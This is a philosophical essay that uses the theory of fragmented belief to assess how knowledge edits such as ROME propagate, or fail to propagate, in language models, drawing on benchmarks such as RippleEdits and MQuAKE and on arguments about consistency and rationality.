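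This limits what can count as a context, because the place where someone learned a fact is settled before anyone tests them on it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum support the idea with an experiment in which participants memorised a list of twenty everyday objects and later a second list. Before the second list, the experimenters reminded some participants of the first one and took them back to the same room. When these participants tried to recall the first list, they included many objects from the second, but they did not include objects from the first when recalling the second. Participants who learned the second list in a different room, with a different experimenter and no reminder, mixed up the lists much less. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, the room and the reminder reopened the first fragment, and the new objects went into it.

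Another of their examples is closer to editing, because it involves a correction. Participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth said there were cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, and the sixth said there were none. Ten minutes later, 90 per cent of the participants who had seen the correction still mentioned these materials in their answers. One explained that the fire had spread quickly because "oil fires are hard to put out". Participants used the old information to answer questions about causes, even though over 90 per cent remembered the correction when the experimenters asked about it.

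The warehouse results support fragments less strongly than the results with lists of objects do. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that participants filed the false report in a fragment about the causes of the fire and the correction in another, but they concede that the details could be filled in many ways. It would have been more convincing to predict beforehand which questions would bring out which version. They also admit that they have no idea how to tell two separate stores from one store with a poor search procedure. Filing beliefs by surroundings also doesn't separate Ron's play from his advice, although they allow other headings when a subject matters enough to someone.

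Elga and Rayo instead leave open how an agent stores its information. They ask only that the conditions in its table be narrow enough to capture as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but broad enough for the table to describe that behaviour systematically. Two creatures could then have the same information in the same condition even if their minds worked in completely different ways. Elga and Rayo illustrate this with the customers of a bar full of alien species.

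This suits language models better, since a person and a model can have matching tables even if a brain is nothing like a set of parameters. It also lets researchers test for fragments using only a model's answers. The weakness is that "a good balance" is a matter of judgment, so a researcher who wants to rescue a favourite editing method could judge generously. Asking for predictions makes the requirement stricter. In the imaginary model's table, the direct and reworded questions can share a row because both ask which club Messi plays for. If the row is right, the model should also answer "Inter Miami" to other questions of that kind, which is easy to check.

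### The bad player who knows the rules

In the 2004 blog post *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that fragments don't even explain the mistakes Stalnaker introduced them for. Schwarz imagines playing chess badly. He knows the rules and sees the position, which together entail that one move is better than another, but he chooses the worse one. Fragments would explain this only if the part of his mind that chose the move lacked either the rules or the position, but he used both when he chose.

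Soysal agrees that some people are fragmented but thinks it implausible that every missed consequence is a case of fragmentation. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, prove a general version of the point. Suppose a fragment is a set of possible worlds, and someone has a few premises and rules of inference in it. Every conclusion that follows from the premises by those rules is then true in every world in the set, however long the proof. Each fragment is therefore still logically omniscient.

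The defender can split the fragments further, so that no fragment contains both the premises and the rule. Bjerring and Tang reply that we then could not predict even the simplest reasoning. If someone believed that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, we could not predict that they would conclude that it has many fountains. Elga and Rayo try to avoid both results by including in each condition the sentences the agent is attending to, and requiring the agent to respect only the obvious entailments between those sentences. But this narrows the conditions, which brings back the worry about triviality.

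In a later post, *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz calls fragmentation a "crude simplification". A weak player can typically combine and act on two or three relevant facts, but not seven or eight. He thinks the difficulty is often in finding information and converting it into a usable form. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* illustrates a similar idea with a simple machine that checks whether one formula follows from another and stops after a fixed time. Given three formulas, it may confirm that the second follows from the first and the third from the second, but run out of time before confirming that the third follows from the first. The time limit explains this failure without requiring two bodies of belief.

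The paper applies the same explanation to Lewis. Perhaps on Nassau Street he never worked out that the railway ran east-west, and would not have said so if asked. In that case, the prediction based on his fragment would be false, and it would be better to describe him as believing separate sentences that he had not yet combined.

These objections are convincing against the claim that each fragment contains everything that follows from it, but context-relative consistency, as defined here, doesn't require this. Schwarz's bad player has overlooked a checkmate, which is a failure of closure and doesn't make his beliefs contradictory. Ron's case is different, because a limit on processing could explain a lack of useful advice about strategy but not, by itself, why he confidently gives advice that conflicts with his own play.

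With an edited model, the two kinds of failure are easy to confuse in the third row of the table. If the model answers "I don't know" when asked which league Messi plays in, it may only have missed a step. If it answers "the French league", it has used outdated information, but it may have fallen back on the old answer because it couldn't work out the new one. Researchers can check by asking two-step questions about unedited facts. If the model fails those just as often, it is bad at two-step questions in general, and there is no reason to attribute a separate fragment to it for them.

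### A test for contexts

In his first post, Schwarz also sets conditions for positing fragments. A belief must best explain some of the agent's actions, its absence must best explain others, and a change of mind must not account for the difference. He adds that an explanation with undivided beliefs is usually better when one is available. If someone says they are a vegetarian while eating a steak, we should first ask whether they mean something unusual by "vegetarian".

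These conditions and the reply to the triviality objection suggest a test for edited models. A context counts only if researchers can specify it before they see the model's answers and can use it to predict answers they have not yet seen. They can specify it by the task, the wording, the language of the prompt or anything else they can identify in advance.

Suppose five of the ten questions about Messi come from a football quiz and five from travel planning, and the researchers record this division before looking at any answers. They then look at one answer from each group. The quiz answer fits Inter Miami and the travel answer fits Paris Saint-Germain, so they predict that the other four answers in each group will fit the same club as the first. A model that chose between the clubs at random would have a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight predictions. If all ten answers had fitted Inter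 Miami, one row would have been enough, and there would have been no sign of fragmentation.

Real models will rarely be this tidy, so researchers have to check whether the two-row table predicts new answers better than a single row plus some random mistakes. They may also notice a pattern only after seeing the answers, for instance that the model gave the old club whenever a question mentioned money. They can treat that as a proposed context, but they need fresh questions to test whether it is one.

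## A believer who cannot help accepting what it is told: can fragmentation be rational?

Suppose researchers can predict, from the type of task, which of two incompatible claims an edited model will use. Merging the fragments to fix this apparent defect could make the model worse, because it would spread whichever claim the model kept to other tasks, and that claim might be bad information.

People may have less control over their beliefs than they suppose. Bongiorno's *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions* defines the Spinozan theory as the view that merely representing a claim to yourself leads you to believe it immediately. Mandelbaum (2014) compares belief to anger. You can be angry at a rock while knowing that it's silly, and he thinks people generally believe what others say even when they know it is false. On his view, the process that forms beliefs at first ignores what a person already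 believes. Steinberg traces the theory to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's work in the early 1990s, and researchers have disputed it ever since. Even if people don't work this way, we can still ask how a believer that did work this way ought to organise its beliefs.

### Containing the damage

In 2008 Egan argued that an agent like this may be more rational if it is fragmented. If you are stuck with an unreliable way of forming beliefs, you can limit the damage by keeping the beliefs it produces in one fragment. You then won't combine them with your other beliefs to reach further false conclusions, and they will misdirect only part of your behaviour. The argument applies even to an agent with unlimited memory and time to reason, since it could still start from bad beliefs.

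Egan also gives a simple reason to doubt that unity is always better. Suppose the evidence strongly suggests that a bridge is closed. One driver believes in every context that it is open. When discussing the news, another driver believes it is closed, but he has no opinion when planning a route. The first driver is unified and consistent, but the second has responded better to the evidence. A third driver who believed in every context that the bridge was closed would do better than both. The 2008 argument is about agents whose way of forming beliefs keeps them from being like the third driver.

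An edited model resembles the credulous believer. A typical weight edit consists of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in" and the answer "London". Hase and colleagues point out that the edit comes with no source, evidence or conversation. The model has nothing to help it judge whether to believe the claim. By contrast, when users try to persuade chatbots of false claims, the chatbots accept some and reject others.

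Hase and colleagues also doubt that a few steps of training on one answer would trigger any ability the model has to revise its beliefs. Models learn from a fixed body of text and a fixed set of human ratings, and neither requires them to fit new information into what they already believe. However, models sometimes learn more during further training from sources that have proved informative, which is some evidence against this doubt.

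The comparison is limited because the model's developers may have evaluated the new fact even if the model doesn't. If they correct a drug dose after careful checking, the new figure is more reliable than the old one, and Egan's argument gives them no reason to confine it to certain contexts. The argument is stronger for facts that developers doubt, or whose consequences they can't foresee. Hase and colleagues imagine editing a model to believe that the moon is made of cheese. Nobody knows whether the model should then conclude that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock, so using the new fact in fewer contexts reduces the risk of error.

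### Ten contexts and one uncertain fact

Suppose a new fact has a probability of 0.8, and a model could act on it in ten contexts. In every context, acting on the fact gains 1 unit if it is true, and not acting gains and loses nothing. In six low-stakes contexts, acting loses 1 unit if the fact is false, so the expected gain in each is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. In the other four, acting loses 9 units if the fact is false, so the expected result in each is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.

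| Where the model acts on the fact | Result if true | Result if false | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all ten contexts | +10 | −42 | −0.4 |
| In the six low-stakes contexts only | +6 | −6 | +3.6 |
| In the four high-stakes contexts only | +4 | −36 | −4.0 |

Confining the fact to the low-stakes contexts turns an expected loss of 0.4 into an expected gain of 3.6. Confining it to the wrong contexts is worse than letting it spread everywhere, so an edit that fragments a model by accident may do harm even when a well-planned division would help. The advantage of confinement also depends on how doubtful the fact is. If the probability that it is true were 0.95, acting on it everywhere would yield an expected gain of 7.4, while confining it would yield only 5.4.

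However, the example does not show that anyone needs fragments. A unified agent with a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.8 in every context would make the same choices. Acting on the fact is worthwhile in the low-stakes contexts if the fact's probability is above 0.5, and in the high-stakes contexts if it is above 0.9. The unified agent would therefore act in the six low-stakes contexts and decline in the four high-stakes ones, for the same expected gain of 3.6. Its decisions differ because the stakes differ, while its belief stays the same. Egan mentions a similar case, in which an animal does well to behave as if a predator were nearby even when the evidence is against it, because fleeing needlessly is less harmful than being eaten. The animal could do this with a single, accurate estimate of the danger.

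This reply is decisive wherever the agent can hold the belief at 0.8. The credulous believer can't, because it accepts the claim outright. Editing a flat assertion into a model may have the same result. A model that treated the fact as certain would expect to gain 10 units by acting on it everywhere, when the true expectation is a loss of 0.4. Confining the belief would then be a second-best remedy, for when nobody can give the model the right degree of confidence.

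It is not clear how to edit a model's degree of confidence. Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring it by asking the model whether something is the case, adding up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, and dividing by the total for yes and no together. If a model gives 0.6 to saying yes, 0.15 to saying no and the remaining 0.25 to evasive answers, its credence is 0.6 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8. But Hase and colleagues note that a model can also express confidence in words. It might give a probability of 80 per cent to naming *Cowboy Carter* as Beyoncé's latest album, or it might be certain to reply, "I'm 80 per cent sure it's *Cowboy Carter*." Developers who wanted to raise its confidence to 95 per cent could adjust the probability of the title without changing how sure the model says it is.

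The right probability for "yes" would not guarantee the right decisions either. If the model picked its answers at random according to their probabilities, it would act on the fact 80 per cent of the time, whatever the stakes. Its expected result would be 0.8 × −0.4 = −0.32, hardly better than if it were certain. To gain the full 3.6, it has to weigh the probability against the stakes. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that capable models can do something like this with cases described in the prompt, since one number predicted both their stated probabilities and their decisions. SDF might extend this ability to facts stored in the parameters, if the training documents presented the new fact as likely but unsettled. If that worked, Egan's argument would no longer favour confinement.

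The example also assumes that a model does nothing when it doesn't act on the new fact. A real edited model may act on the old fact instead. Suppose the old fact is true whenever the new one is false, and acting on it has the same high-stakes payoffs. Each high-stakes context then yields 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 9 = −7, and the total for all ten contexts is 3.6 − 28 = −24.4, so confinement would produce a large loss. To avoid this, the model would have to suspend judgment outside the edit's contexts, or at least ask someone, which is more than most people would mean by leaving the rest of the model alone.

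### Too much to search

A different defence of fragmentation starts from limited resources. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, describes a man who wants to know whether a gasoline tank is empty and holds a lit match nearby to see inside. He knows that flames ignite gasoline and that his match has a flame. But he has filed the first belief under ways of starting fires and is thinking of the match as a source of light, so he never connects the two. Scientists make similar mistakes. At least a decade before Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds left clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot meant no bacteria were growing there. They treated the spots as a sign of contamination and did not consider that moulds might release something that stopped bacterial growth.

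Cherniak argues that we can't avoid this risk by searching everything we know before we act. Psychologists estimate that short-term memory, which holds a person's current thoughts, has room for roughly six items. Long-term memory holds vastly more, but the beliefs in it can affect reasoning or action only when the person recalls them. Testing a new belief against every combination of old ones is impractical, because just thirty beliefs have more than a billion combinations. A person therefore has to search a small part of memory, and the search will do better than chance only if related beliefs are stored together in compartments. Conflicts between beliefs in different compartments then often go unnoticed, and Cherniak concludes that "Global rationality requires some local irrationality."

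Cherniak's argument supports a position between the two standards of consistency. He expects more of beliefs a person is considering together than of beliefs in storage, much as context-relative consistency does. But he does not excuse every conflict between compartments. A mind with too many small, sealed compartments breaks into unrelated pieces, and one with a few large ones begins to look like a split personality. Even a reasonable number of compartments won't help if they separate beliefs the person often needs to combine. He claims only that some division is necessary, not that human memory is arranged in the best possible way.

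The argument applies less directly to language models. A model does not look through a store of sentences for the ones it needs, and in many models the same parameters contribute to every answer. But its developers do face a search like the one Cherniak describes. To guarantee global consistency after an edit, they would have to compare the new fact with every combination of the model's other beliefs.

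Seth Yalcin, from whom Egan borrowed the image of an atlas, defends rational fragmentation without relying on limited memory. He treats beliefs as relative to questions, and each question divides up the possibilities differently. Someone asking when the next train leaves needs to distinguish possible departure times but not possible layouts of the track. It seems wrong to call this person irrational for having no view about the track while reading the timetable.

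That is a good defence of gaps between fragments, but it less clearly excuses contradictions, such as believing that a train leaves at noon when answering one question and at one o'clock when answering another. Möller Kalpak argues that, without further constraints on rationality, Yalcin's model risks counting too many beliefs as rational, including delusions. Edits raise a similar worry, because dividing a language model's beliefs by question would make it easy to protect almost any falsehood from criticism if the model used it to answer only one question.

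### Which fragments should hear the news?

If some division is acceptable, we need to know which fragments new information should reach. Egan points out that evidence does not reach every fragment. If it did, a person's fragments would grow more alike, and it would be hard to explain how anyone became fragmented. For example, Lucille saw the film but could use the name Gretl in only some of her answers, and the person in the power cut applied the news to the television but not to the computer.

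Corrections can be just as patchy. Someone may give up a discredited report but keep the conclusions they drew from it. To describe such a person fully, we would have to expand each pair of context and worlds to a triple (cᵢ, Wᵢ, Eᵢ), where Eᵢ is the kind of evidence that changes the beliefs in fragment i.

The theory of how a unified agent should learn is well developed. In the usual version, an agent that learns P replaces each of its probabilities with the probability given P. There is no accepted counterpart for fragmented agents. Egan thinks it may be wrong for them to update every fragment this way, since that would also spread beliefs produced by an unreliable source.

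He does offer partial guidance. If the evidence supports a claim, it is usually better to have the claim available for more purposes. The kind of purpose matters too, since a driver in Baltimore needs to recall the streets of Baltimore, not those of New Brunswick. In *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021), Egan suggests grading agents by how widely their updates spread, so that an update can miss some fragments without counting as a complete failure.

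Such a grade would suit edited models better than a pass or fail, but it can't just count contexts. Egan makes the same point about counting fragments. In the example with ten contexts, at a probability of 0.8, a flat assertion that reaches all ten does worse than one that reaches only the six where mistakes do little harm. A useful grade would have to account for how well supported the fact is and how much harm each mistake would do.

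### A guaranteed loss

The best-known argument for unity is that an agent whose degrees of belief don't fit together may accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book. Suppose a bet pays 1 unit if some claim is true and nothing otherwise. In one context an agent has a credence of 0.9 in the claim, so it regards 0.9 as a fair price and buys the bet. In another context its credence is 0.2, so it sells the same bet for 0.2. If the claim is true, the agent collects 1 unit and pays out 1 unit, and if it is false, neither bet pays, so the agent loses 0.7 either way.

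Models may be open to such losses even without an edit. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein imagines asking a model, in separate prompts, how likely A is, how likely B is, and how likely it is that A or B is true. A and B can't both be true, so the first two answers should add up to the third. Suppose the model is undecided between three views.

| Weight the model gives the view | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
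|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent. But if the model always gives the most likely answer, it will output 30 per cent for A, 40 per cent for B and 30 per cent for "A or B", since two views with a combined weight of 0.6 give that last figure. If it bets accordingly, it will pay 30 dollars for a 100-dollar bet on A and 40 dollars for one on B, and sell a 100-dollar bet on "A or B" for 30 dollars. The payouts cancel, so it loses 40 dollars whatever happens. A person with the same doubts could average the three views and answer 21 per cent for A, 25 per cent for B and 46 per cent for "A or B", so that the first two figures add up to the third.

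Goldstein regards this as a limit on anything that works by predicting the next word. The paper's title is stronger than this example supports, because a model whose most likely answers were the averages would avoid the loss. The problem also disappears if the model always gives its most likely answer and a single view has more than half the weight. Goldstein accepts that a model may avoid the result within one conversation, where its earlier answers are part of the prompt. He therefore distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context, which lasts for only one conversation. If only the second is an agent, credences of 0.9 and 0.2 in two conversations are a disagreement between two agents, and people often disagree like this without either being irrational.

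### Whose money is it?

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) discuss attempts to measure belief by offering bets. They note that a language model has no money to lose, cannot receive the payment, and might not care about money even if it could. They add that each new conversation starts with the model in the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. A bookmaker could therefore repeat the same trick indefinitely, but whoever owned the account would bear the loss.

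Suppose the two contexts belong to different customers with separate accounts. One customer's assistant buys the bet for 0.9 and the other's sells it for 0.2. Neither customer is certain to lose. If the true probability is 0.8, the buyer's expected loss is 0.1 and the seller's is 0.6. The total is still 0.7, as it would be for any other probability. Separating the accounts only divides this loss between the customers, and developers responsible for both should care about the total.

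The loss disappears if one of the trades never takes place. A model that believes one thing in a pub quiz and another when writing fiction may never have to act on both beliefs in ways that cause anyone a loss. Confining the uncertain fact to six low-stakes contexts is safe for another reason, because an agent with any single credence between 0.5 and 0.9 would also act in those six and decline in the other four, so those ten choices alone can't produce a guaranteed loss. But no single credence would lead an agent to buy at 0.9 and sell at 0.2. The sure-loss argument therefore counts against fragments that take opposite sides of the same question, and only when someone bears the results of acting on both.

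### Truth, coherence and what they cost

One could also demand coherence for the sake of truth, whether or not anyone loses money. Hofweber and colleagues say people face this demand because they learn from a world that contains no contradictions. They think a model faces it only once truth is a standard for its internal states. Rewarding truthful answers can establish that standard, and perhaps so can training on text selected for being true or connecting the model to the world through a camera. They admit that the link to truth may be looser than this suggests, because human raters reward what they believe to be true.

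On this account, the demand for consistency applies to most chatbots that people use, even if their beliefs are divided by context. But if consistency matters because contradictory beliefs can't all be true, then consistency is a poor reason to replace partly true beliefs with consistently false ones. Suppose a mistaken edit has reached half of a model's contexts. Spreading it to the other half would remove the contradiction but make the model wrong in every context. Developers should remove the edit instead, and until they can, they have reason to keep the model fragmented.

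Consistency also takes effort that an agent could spend on something else. Hase and colleagues treat the ideal Bayesian agent, whose credences always obey the laws of probability, as the gold standard for belief revision, and find that edited models fall well short of it. Yet they warn against pursuing "coherence at all cost". Someone who sees something puzzling normally thinks about it for a while and then moves on, without working out everything that might follow. A model that acts on its own would have to make a similar trade-off between making its beliefs consistent and doing its job.

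They complain that comparisons of editing methods don't hold the amount of computation fixed. Many current methods need no more than 20 to 40 small adjustments to the parameters, but a future method might trace a new fact through a large network of related facts and correct each one. It could score highest on every test of consistency and still need too much computation for a developer with thousands of facts to update. If computation is limited, that developer would do better to fix conflicts like the one between the drug dose a model gives doctors and the dose it writes into hospital software before those in the football quiz.

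## A changed fact that does not reach its consequences

The case for leaving an edited model fragmented assumes that the model has fragments and that someone can find their boundaries. A well-known weight edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome is a good test of this assumption, because researchers know which part of the network the edit changes and have tested the edited model with many prompt wordings.

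### How the edit overwrites an association

The edit uses ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the words "The Space Needle", which usually made the model stop giving that answer. In a third run they kept the noise but restored the network's original internal state at a single word and layer, and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

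Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the middle layers at the last word of the subject was one of the most effective repairs. Restoring only the feedforward block there, which processes each word separately, recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention, which carries information between words, recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that the feedforward blocks in these layers look up facts about the subject.

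They treat one matrix in such a block, W, as a memory. A vector k, the key, represents the subject, and Wk, the value, carries what the model recalls about it. To move the Eiffel Tower, they compute its key k\*, search for a value v\* that makes the model continue with "Rome", and change the matrix so that k\* now produces v\*:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C describes how keys vary across ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output shifts in the same direction by a fraction of the full amount:

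(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

The edit pushes a prompt towards Rome in proportion to the fraction its key gives, so a fraction of 0.9 gets nine-tenths of the push. It therefore affects any prompt whose key resembles the Eiffel Tower's, whether or not the new fact is relevant to that prompt. Meng and colleagues warned that such edits work in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

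### Which wordings it reached

Thibodeau (2022), in *But is it really in Rome?*, tested the edit on prompts that named the tower and prompts that did not. Asked how to get to the Eiffel Tower, the edited model gave directions past the Colosseum. But it completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum", and "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower". When the prompt did not contain the words "Eiffel Tower", the model responded as it would have without the edit.

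Other edits had similar results. After an edit changed the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model gave English when a prompt named her, but French when it described her as the lead actress of one of her films. After an edit changed Jeff Bezos's mother tongue from English to French, the model gave French whenever a prompt named him, but Spanish when it called him "the founder of Amazon".

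However, an edit sometimes affects more than the name it targets. Thibodeau also edited a model to answer that cheese comes from cow dung, and this sometimes changed its answers about cheddar, feta and gouda. This is consistent with the formula, since related words may have similar keys.

The usual tests had missed most of this. Meng and colleagues found that models edited with ROME assigned the new fact a higher probability than the old one on 96.4 per cent of reworded prompts, but a rewording normally keeps the subject's name.

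### Six kinds of consequence

Cohen and colleagues tested consequences on a larger scale with RippleEdits, a collection of edits to recent facts, random facts and facts about popular subjects. Each edit has an average of about 19 to 27 test questions. They scored only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test questions whose original answers the model had known before the edit.

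The table illustrates their six kinds of question with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Each score is the percentage of questions that LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, answered correctly across all the edits to popular subjects. For the last column, the researchers did not change the model's parameters but put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that".

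| Kind of question | What should hold after the edit | ROME | Fact in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Nicholas's siblings include Prince | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas's | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Nicholas | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson's siblings include Nicholas | 100 | 100 |
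| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | 20.6 | 78.0 |

The edits carried over to other names for a subject but rarely to descriptions, as Thibodeau had found. Some aliases, like Prince Roger Nelson's, share a word with the usual name, which may help. But naming the subject was not enough for the model to use the new fact in a further step, as the second row shows. ROME also changed most answers that should have stayed the same. LLaMA did much better with the fact in its prompt, so it could often draw the consequences, but the weight edit had not made the fact available for that purpose.

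A fragmented model should fall back on its old information where the edit doesn't reach. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of LLaMA's failures after ROME edits, and the model gave the old answer in only 20.5 per cent of them. It avoided answering in 45 per cent, with text such as "unknown", and gave some other wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5 per cent. These figures somewhat understate how often the model kept old information, because the old answer to questions like the one about Prince's mother is correct and doesn't count as a failure. Even so, many of the failures don't look like a return to earlier beliefs.

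### Chains of facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses questions that require a model to combine two to four facts. In one, the model must name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. Before the edits, the creator is Andrew Stanton, his employer is Pixar, and the answer is Emeryville. One edit makes James Watt the creator, and another moves the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the answer should become Beijing.

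After being edited with ROME, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, recalled 88.3 per cent of the new facts but correctly answered only 7.4 per cent of the chained questions, even though it needed to get just one of three wordings right. Before editing, it had correctly answered 40.5 per cent of the original versions of those questions.

A general weakness at multi-step questions explains only part of the low score. The edited model could recall every fact in a chain 84.6 per cent of the time. If it had combined them as well as the unedited model did, it would have scored about 34 per cent (0.846 × 40.5). This estimate is too high if the unedited model got some of its answers directly from its training text, without combining facts.

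Letting the edited model write out its reasoning raised its score to 19.9 per cent, while the unedited model stayed at about 40 per cent. The way ROME works suggests a reason. The original question never mentions the University of Glasgow, but once the model writes that name, the name can trigger the second edit.

### A comparison with exact probabilities

RippleEdits and MQuAKE only score answers as right or wrong. Hase and colleagues wanted to measure how far an edited model's probabilities were from ideal ones, which is impossible to do exactly for a model trained on ordinary text. They therefore trained a small, 83-million-parameter model from scratch on statements about an artificial world in which some facts make others likely. For example, where someone studied affects which job they probably have.

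A separate Bayesian model counted the same statements and supplied the ideal answers. It calculates the probability that person s has job j by averaging over the places u where s might have studied:

P(j | s) = Σᵤ P(j | u) P(u | s)

Suppose, using invented figures, that an edited model assigns a 95 per cent probability to someone having studied at San Salvador University, where 60 per cent of former students become politicians. Only 10 per cent do at the one alternative. The model should then assign a probability of 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.575 to this person being a politician.

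Hase and colleagues edited their language model with a rank-one update trained on the new fact, a method comparable to ROME. When an edit should have changed a linked answer, the model always learned the new fact itself but kept giving the old linked answer, so its accuracy on the linked facts fell from 97 per cent to 1 per cent. The average gap between its probabilities for the linked facts and the ideal probabilities grew from 0.34 to 0.59.

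Failing to update the consequences of a changed fact is a serious failure of learning, but it isn't an inconsistency in the sense used here. In one example, the model accepted that a woman had studied at San Salvador University but still treated her as a Hollywood producer, though the evidence favoured her being a politician. A Hollywood producer could have studied there, so the two beliefs are globally consistent. The model fails the stricter requirement that its degrees of belief fit together.

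The model also failed logical tests. After learning the new fact, it did not give a high probability to the claim that the sentence stating that fact was true. But its average error on such claims was already 0.38 before those edits and rose to 0.53 afterwards, while its errors on statements using "and" or "or" hardly changed.

### Weight edits in 2026

Later work partly explains why the consequences fail to change. A model tends to complete the first step of a two-step question in its earlier layers and the second in later ones, so an edit at one depth may come too late for one question and too early for another. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested this on GPT-J with two-step questions from MQuAKE. An edit in layer 5 gave 28.3 per cent accuracy when the first step needed the new fact, but 3.9 per cent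 when the second step did. An edit in layer 20 gave 3.3 and 10.0 per cent respectively.

They then wrote the same fact into six layers. Average accuracy rose to 31.6 per cent, from 16.1 per cent when they edited only layer 5. But the share of facts about similar subjects that the edit left intact fell from 76.3 to 17.0 per cent, and the model's writing became far more repetitive.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that after editing with ROME, Llama-3-8B answered 4.0 per cent of MQuAKE questions correctly and Qwen2.5-14B answered none. Their own method leaves the parameters unchanged and looks up separately stored new facts at each step. It scored 53.1 and 38.9 per cent on the same two models. They attribute ROME's scores to the large number of changes to the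 parameters, so these figures are a poor guide to the effect of a single edit.

*Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines single edits, including one that makes a model say that the basketball player Klay Thompson has changed teams. Before the edit, when asked whether Thompson's long-time teammate Stephen Curry had ever changed teams, the model correctly named the Golden State Warriors as Curry's only team. After the edit, it wrote that Curry had won a championship with the Toronto Raptors. The edit still received full marks on the standard measures.

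To detect such damage, Gu and colleagues asked each question in several equivalent wordings and sampled several answers to each. They measured how much the answers varied between repetitions and between wordings, averaged the two into an uncertainty score U, and calculated its relative growth:

ΔU = (U after − U before) / U before

With ROME and two related methods, uncertainty grew by 12 to 86 per cent in every combination of model and dataset tested. It also grew with IKE, which the paper lists as a weight update although it works through the prompt. Changes to the parameters may therefore not be the only cause.

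Gu and colleagues compared ΔU with human ratings on 20 main questions and related questions. The ratings fell after editing with all three methods, which supports the claim of hidden damage. They are weaker evidence that ΔU measures the size of that damage, because a method called MEMIT lowered the average rating slightly more than ROME did but increased uncertainty less.

Fragments might explain why a model's answers vary between wordings, but not why they vary when the same prompt is repeated. U averages both kinds of variation, so we can't tell from the published figures how much of the growth could be due to fragments.

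### Facts with coherent neighbours

An edit that reached the related facts might also be harder to overturn. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, studied this with facts that models had already learned. They took 995 questions that one model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, then added misleading context, such as several other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Accuracy dropped to 33.8 per cent, so a model can evidently give the same answer every time and still change it when the context is misleading.

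Xu and colleagues suspected that facts survive better when the model also knows the facts around them. For each of 2,000 facts that don't change over time, they collected about eight neighbours, such as background information and logical implications. They scored each fact by multiplying how often the model answered the main question correctly, p₀, by the geometric mean of its success on m neighbouring questions:

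S = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

If the model always gets a fact right, and gets the fact's three neighbours right 90, 90 and 40 per cent of the time, the fact would score about 0.69.

Among facts that the models had almost always got right, accuracy fell less on those with high scores. Under pressure from other agents, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 per cent on the top-scoring 35 per cent of facts and by 28.8 per cent on the bottom 35 per cent. The three other models showed a similar difference. This is a correlation, and a model might learn both a fact and its related facts well because the fact appears often in training text.

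Xu and colleagues also taught a model 100 facts it hadn't known. After training on reworded questions, its accuracy averaged 30.9 per cent when it was given misleading context. Training on questions based on supporting evidence did little better, at 33.4 per cent. Their own method trained the model to give the same answer whether or not other text, some of it about related facts, came first, and it reached 60.6 per cent. Most of the improvement seems to come from practice at ignoring distractions.

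The study offers limited support for spreading an edit widely, since its facts were true and it tested no weight edits. If the result carries over, developers who correct a drug dose have a further reason to update everything connected with it, because users and documents will go on repeating the old figure. For a doubtful or deliberately false fact, the same firmness is a drawback. Xu and colleagues themselves warn that training of this kind could protect false information from correction. (SDF, which puts many related facts into its training documents, raises this issue more directly than ROME does.)

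### A context, or a response to a name?

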